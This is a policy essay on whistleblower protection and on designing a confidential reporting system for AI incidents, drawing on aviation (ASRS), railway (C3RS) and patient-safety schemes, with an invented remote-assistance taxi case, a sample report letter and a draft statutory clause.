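There are no official figures yet on the use of SB 53's channels. California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of covered employees' reports each year from 2027. Until then, the best count comes from AIWI, which reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 from AI and big technology companies. Six involved named people, who had all first tried to raise their concerns inside the company. The other 16, between March 2025 and February 2026, involved anonymous insiders, who all went through journalists.

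AIWI drew its cases from public sources, so its count would not include reports made quietly to a regulator. The count therefore can't show that most insiders prefer the press, but it includes at least 16 cases in which people took a route that US whistleblower law mostly leaves unprotected. AIWI says that in each case the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. Anonymity may not have kept these people safe either. In one case, OpenAI's security team allegedly used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

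It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has retaliated. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the motive. The company holds the evidence that could, such as messages between managers from before her objection.

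A worker who wins a legal case may still not recover what they lost. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he is still out of work.

### Writing the report

AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before they raise a concern even inside the company. A lawyer can work out which law applies and help with the wording, which matters because the laws protect particular kinds of statement. For the operator in New York or Illinois, a first report might read:

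> I work for [contractor] as a remote-assistance operator. I am reporting a practice of my employer that I believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety. We approve driving paths for [taxi company] from camera images that often arrive late, and the contractor measures how fast we answer. On [dates] a car set off toward a cyclist who did not appear in the late image. I reported the delay to [name] on [dates] and have had no reply. I believe this may also break [rule, if known]. I have left out technical details that may be trade secrets. Please tell me whether you can keep my name confidential, and from whom.

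In California she would need to put the suspected violation first, since reporting the danger alone would not protect her there. If she can't identify one, she should ask her lawyer, before she sends anything, to look for a rule the practice might break. She should also save the agency's reply to her last request, because SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

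## Designing a confidential reporting system for AI incidents

Much of what frontline witnesses know doesn't fit a whistleblower report, which usually has to allege a violation or a danger. The remote-assistance operator in the invented taxi case saw two near misses, and she may have contributed to them by answering too quickly. She needs a way to report them without accusing anyone or risking her job. US aviation workers have had one since 1976.

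### The US aviation system, step by step

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA, there was no way at the time to share the United pilot's experience with other airlines.

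The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 that offered a limited waiver of penalties to people who used it. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how pilots and others distrusted a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

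NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation fills in a form. A strip at the top carries their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything the form leaves out.
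4. NASA removes every detail that might identify the reporter, returns the strip as a receipt and destroys the original report.
5. The record goes into a public database. If it describes a hazard, NASA also sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.

The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They can't order anyone to fix a problem, but their alerts often lead to a fix. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots found hard to see in bad weather.

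NASA keeps a reporter's identity just long enough to call her back with any questions about her report. A fully anonymous form would protect her better, but nobody could ask her what she meant. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) reports no breach of confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

The FAA also gives people a selfish reason to report. It can't use the report against them, though it may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

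- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The returned strip provides the proof.

Reports of accidents and crimes get none of this protection. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. If the taxi were an aircraft, the operator's reports of her two near misses would qualify for confidentiality, but her account of the crash would not. A reporting system for AI incidents that copied ASRS would need another way to protect witnesses to serious harm.

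### Why two million reports don't give an accident rate

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports. Monthly intake had grown about 22-fold, from about 400 in the early days to 8,841, but the danger of flying had not necessarily risen in proportion.

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people choose to report. Suppose an airline has 50 near misses one year and its crews report 20% of them. The next year it has 40 and they report half. Reports double from 10 to 20, although there were fewer near misses. Nobody can work out the true figures from the reports alone. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop alone doesn't show whether each flight became safer.

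The reports are also unverified. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that some people report mainly to limit their own punishment. It advises against using the data to measure trends but recommends using it to find hazards. An AI incident database would have the same limits, and a company might have many reports simply because its staff trust the system.

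Most aviation reports to NASA now arrive through employers. NASA's *Supporting Statement* (2025) projects about 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own reporting schemes. A new reporting system for AI incidents could not count on anything like that volume, because few of its reporters would already have a trusted scheme at work.

### The railway version and its troubles

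The Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway regulator, began testing a similar programme called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. NASA also receives these reports. It removes names and sends the reports to a peer review team of managers, union representatives and a federal inspector, who look for causes and propose fixes.

Railway workers get more protection than pilots in one respect. NASA explains that agreements between each railway, its unions and the regulator protect a person who reports a qualifying event from discipline by the employer as well as from federal enforcement. The Federal Railroad Administration's final rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, wrote long-standing waivers for participating railways into the agency's regulations.

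But railways have to join before their staff can use it. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that only 23 of nearly 800 had joined by August 2022. BLET, a union for train crews, blames the largest freight railways, which it says want to keep the power to discipline staff. It also says some participants can cite studies showing about 20% fewer accidents. That figure deserves some caution, since the union supports the programme and railways that volunteer may be more careful anyway.

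The evaluations are more useful for the problems they describe. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that small railways struggled to keep reporters' identities secret, that reports often lacked detail and that processing was slow. Of the repairs that followed, about 44% were administrative or organisational, 27% were symbolic (usually signs and warnings) and only 15.5% were engineering changes.

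All the large freight railways promised in March 2023 to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial that one of them then ran at three terminals. Workers doubted that the system would protect them, perhaps because the trial was due to last only a year and the company had dropped earlier safety schemes after a year. New staff missed the training. One team corrected some outdated terminology at its own terminal. Its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but the correction did not reach them.

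A 2026 bill would make the largest railways and Amtrak take part in confidential reporting for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. The regulator's first trial ran for five years, and two may be too few for workers to see that nobody gets punished for reporting.

### Patient safety in the United States and England

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals send accounts of errors to outside patient-safety organisations for analysis. The law makes this material confidential and privileged, so an injured patient's lawyers usually can't get it. It also bars hospitals from punishing a worker who reports in good faith. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

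A 2019 review by the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. Hospitals were less sure what the Act protected, and have fought patients over this in court. Judges in Kentucky and Florida have refused to let hospitals use the Act to withhold reports that state law already required. The national database for pooling reports opened only in 2019, fourteen years after the Act.

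England protects interviews rather than reports. Since October 2023, its Health Services Safety Investigations Body has worked under a law that creates a "safe space". The body chooses which patient-safety problems to investigate and can compel people to answer its questions. In return, it may not disclose what they say except in narrow cases, such as a serious and continuing risk to patients, and unauthorised disclosure is a crime. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice require its disclosure and outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety.

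It is hard to tell how much more candid this makes staff, because nobody can interview the same nurse with and without the protection. The body's independence is also less secure than it appears in law. In July 2025 a review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, and ministers accepted. The legal protection could survive the move, but a nurse might reasonably distrust the new arrangement, as American pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975.

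### Protecting what a witness says after an accident

Aviation investigators have had a similar rule for much longer. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, a country should not release witnesses' statements to investigators for purposes other than accident investigation, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that and future investigations. Countries apply the rule differently, and the NTSB often publishes its interview transcripts.

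The High Court in London applied a version of this test after the Shoreham air show disaster. On August 22, 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road in Sussex and killed eleven men. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived and spoke to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Sussex Police, who were considering criminal charges, asked the court for his statements, cockpit film, and the results of tests others had done for the investigators.

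In September 2016 the court gave the police the film but not the statements or the test material. It thought releasing the statements would plainly discourage people from speaking candidly to investigators after future accidents. Releasing them would also have been unfair to Hill, because the investigators had the power to make him answer their questions. Both problems were less serious with the film, since the cameras were there for private use and recorded the flight itself.

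Prosecutors still charged Hill with manslaughter even though the statements were kept confidential, and a jury acquitted him in 2019. The police had to build their case from other evidence. After the taxi crash, police could do the same using the logs, the camera images and their own interview with the operator, in which she could have a lawyer and decline to answer.

### Who should run a system for AI

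*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries and finds that few try both to learn from errors and to punish them, because fines deter the people who know most about the errors. An AI incident reporting system would therefore need two routes. Near misses and minor harm would go to a confidential body like NASA's, and serious harm would go to a safety investigator, with a law like England's to protect the interviews.

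Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details. Their systems cause harm in many industries, and their workers rarely have a union to help run a scheme. These doubts are sound, and the railways' experience supports them. They apply most strongly to a scheme that companies can decline to join. ASRS takes reports from anyone, whether or not their employer approves, and a reporting system for AI incidents should do the same.

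The reporting system's host should not regulate AI companies, sell services to them or depend on them for access. This rules out METR, which needs companies' goodwill to gain access. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, warning that companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them unless separate bodies operate, regulate and investigate. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are useful but have no legal power to protect a source.

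In the United States, NASA could start with a confidential reporting system for driverless vehicles. It already runs such systems for aviation and railways, using nearly identical forms, and would mostly need analysts who had worked as remote operators or safety drivers. Another research agency could set up a system for model developers once the first system had built some trust.

A confidential reporting system for AI incidents would not be very expensive, though it would look wasteful at first. NASA estimates that processing reports costs about $3 million a year for each of the aviation and railway programmes. That is roughly $24 per aviation report but $750 per railway report, because the railways send only about 4,000 a year. The cost per report of a new AI incident system would probably start closer to the railway figure, and its funders should expect this.

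### Reporters, NDAs and immunity

Anyone who builds, tests, operates or relies on an AI system at work, including contractors, data labellers and overseas staff, should be able to report incidents. The form should differ by job, because a nurse needs different questions from an on-call engineer. NASA has separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report AI incidents. A good form would ask operators what they saw on screen and leave analysts to work out the cause.

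An NDA could prevent such a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators' agreements with developers include confidentiality exceptions and protection from retaliation. A labeller has no power to negotiate such terms, so the law should provide the confidentiality exception.

The FAA's waiver would also need changing. A pilot fears losing a federal licence, but a remote operator or an engineer usually has no licence to lose. They fear the employer, and sometimes the employer's client. The railway agreements are therefore a better model for immunity, even though the aviation system is a better model for almost everything else. A law might say:

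> No contract, policy or settlement may prevent or penalise a report to [the reporting body]. This applies to anyone who builds, tests, operates, supervises or uses an AI system at work, whoever employs them. An employer, contractor or client may not discipline a person for an unintended error that the person reported within ten days of noticing it. Nobody may obtain the report or the person's name from [the body] for use in a lawsuit, prosecution or disciplinary case. These protections do not cover crimes, deliberate harm or knowingly false reports. They do not make a company's own records confidential.

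A company could still retrain an operator who keeps making the same mistake, and could take her off the queue on full pay during the retraining, but it could not dismiss her for admitting the mistake. The clause leaves out the FAA's five-year condition because no agency keeps an official record of AI workers' violations.

Companies need separate incentives to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe-harbour rules under which a company can receive reduced penalties if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. These rules suit a company's own reports to a regulator, but a worker's confidential report should not benefit the company. If it did, managers might start telling staff what to report.

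### Trade secrets and security flaws

The body needs enough detail to understand a fault, but it doesn't have to publish that detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents, recommends different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases.

They also describe two ways in which someone could abuse a reporting system. An attacker might cause an incident at a rival company so that the resulting report reveals the rival's secrets. Or someone might file many invented reports, then compare them with the published totals to work out what the real ones contained. Call-backs would catch some invented reports, since an analyst who has worked as a remote operator should notice when the person who filed the report hasn't.

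Their paper suggests using broad categories instead of narrative text. That would protect privacy, but the aviation database is so useful for human factors research because of its narratives. No one would have learned from the category "delayed sensor data" that operators used to count to three. A better compromise is to let reporters write freely and have analysts publish a short account in their own words. The rewriting matters because a manager may recognise the reporter's style, and AI tools make it easier to compare a report with thousands of staff messages.

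If a report describes a security flaw, the analyst should tell the company at once and withhold the description until the company has repaired the flaw, or for a fixed period such as 90 days. The body should also be careful about using AI to process reports. Agents that file or analyse reports could leak information, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, and many reporters won't want their account read by a product of the company it concerns.

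### Connecting with mandatory reports

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that more severe incidents can require more paperwork. Sidhu and colleagues describe the EU AI Act's existing deadlines for mandatory reports, which are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Amendments have postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

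A worker should not have to know these categories. The online form can first ask whether anyone was hurt and whether the danger is continuing. If either answer is yes, the form should explain who will receive the report and what protection she has before it asks for her name. NASA does not remove names from accident reports, so a person who uses the wrong form can lose her confidentiality.

A confidential report also should not count as the company's mandatory one. The taxi company would still have to tell NHTSA about the crash within five days, whatever the operator had told the reporting body. European aviation law provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports, requires names to be removed, and limits punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of the reporter.

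### How many people fit the description

Removing a name protects a reporter only if the rest of the report could describe many people. Suppose a manager reads a published report and lists everyone who might have written it:

people who fit = possible reporters × share on that shift × share who noticed the fault

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the published report describes | Possible reporters | On that shift | Noticed the fault | People who fit |
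|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common airliner, evening flights, a confusing runway sign | 20,000 pilots | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 2,500 |
| One taxi service, evening shift, late right-hand camera | 120 operators | 1 in 5 | 1 in 12 | 2 |
| Six taxi services together, evening shift, late right-hand camera | 720 operators | 1 in 5 | 1 in 12 | 12 |
| Six taxi services together, any shift, late information | 720 operators | All | 1 in 3 | 240 |

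With two names on the list, a manager who guesses has an even chance of being right. Pooling reports from six companies raises the number to twelve, but only if the same fault occurs at all six. If just one company has a late camera, its managers will recognise their own equipment and rule out the other five companies, leaving two names again. The description in the last row hides the operator well but is too vague for any engineer to act on.

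Delay can also make the reporter harder to identify. If 60 people work the evening shift at some point in a year, and one in twelve of them notices the fault, a report that gives only the year would fit five people instead of two. But during the delay, cars would keep setting off toward cyclists.

The body can partly avoid this problem by sending the warning well before the report. It could write to all six companies within days and ask each to measure the delay on every camera. The request wouldn't reveal which company the report came from. The other five might spend an afternoon checking for a fault they don't have, but one of them might discover that it has the same fault. The detailed account could wait until at least 20 people fit the description. That threshold is a judgement. A reporter who would rather be identified than wait should be allowed to say so.

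No calculation can hide the identity of someone who has already complained openly. The operator reported the delay twice to her shift lead, who would suspect her as soon as an alert arrived. She would have to rely on the immunity and the law against retaliation. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that people fear identification even in anonymous systems, so a well-designed system may still take years to earn their trust.

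### Does confidentiality shield the company?

An injured cyclist could fairly object that this system keeps the earlier near misses from her, when she needs to know about them more than anyone. Patients' advocates raised a similar objection to England's safe space. A company might also encourage staff to send every concern to the confidential body to keep awkward records out of its own files.

The law should protect the operator's report, her identity and her interview with a safety investigator but, like legal privilege, not the underlying facts. The cyclist's lawyers could still obtain the logs and the two reports to the shift lead, and question the operator under oath about what she saw. The Kentucky and Florida rulings support the same distinction. If the law requires a company to keep a record, sending a copy elsewhere shouldn't make that record secret.

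Two further rules would help the cyclist. A company should have to preserve the evidence and tell an injured person that an AI system was involved, much as English hospitals must tell patients when their care has gone seriously wrong. Her lawyers should also have access to the alerts, which name no witnesses and could prove that the taxi company knew about late images in March and did nothing until the crash in June.

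Companies would dislike the second rule, and some would have a lawyer approve every reply to an alert. That is a real drawback, but a company that repairs the fault promptly has little to fear from the warning letter.

The protection would still keep some evidence from the cyclist. The operator may tell an analyst in confidence that she was tired and barely looked at the image, then remember it differently in court two years later. The cyclist's lawyers would never learn of the first account. But without the protection, she probably would not have given that account to anyone.

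### Measures of success

The total number of reports is a poor measure by itself, for the same reasons that it is useless as an accident rate. Every year, the body should also publish four other measures, which would be more informative.

- **Reports per worker.** If 720 remote operators send 36 reports in a year, that is 5 per 100 workers. The figure should rise in the early years as people hear of the system and see that nobody gets punished. A company far below the others may be safer, or its staff may be afraid, so the body should ask them. Regulators should never rank companies by this number, because managers would then have a reason to discourage reports.
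- **Share from contractors.** This needs comparing with their share of the work. If contractors do 60% of remote assistance but send 15% of the reports, the law or the publicity is not reaching them. The same comparison would work for staff overseas.
- **Time to first interview.** The body should record the days from the event to the report and from the report to the analyst's call. NASA allows five working days just for the first reading, which is slow given how quickly memories fade. Two working days would be a better target. Slow reports suggest that workers are hesitating, and slow calls that the body needs more analysts.
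- **Fixes traced to reports.** Each alert should have a number, a reply from the company and a later check with the people who do the work. NASA has sent about one alert for every 278 reports, so a small system may have few to follow in its first year. The type of repair matters as well as the count, as the railway evaluation showed. At the taxi company, a faster camera link should count as an engineering fix, and a memo telling operators to look more carefully should go in a separate column.
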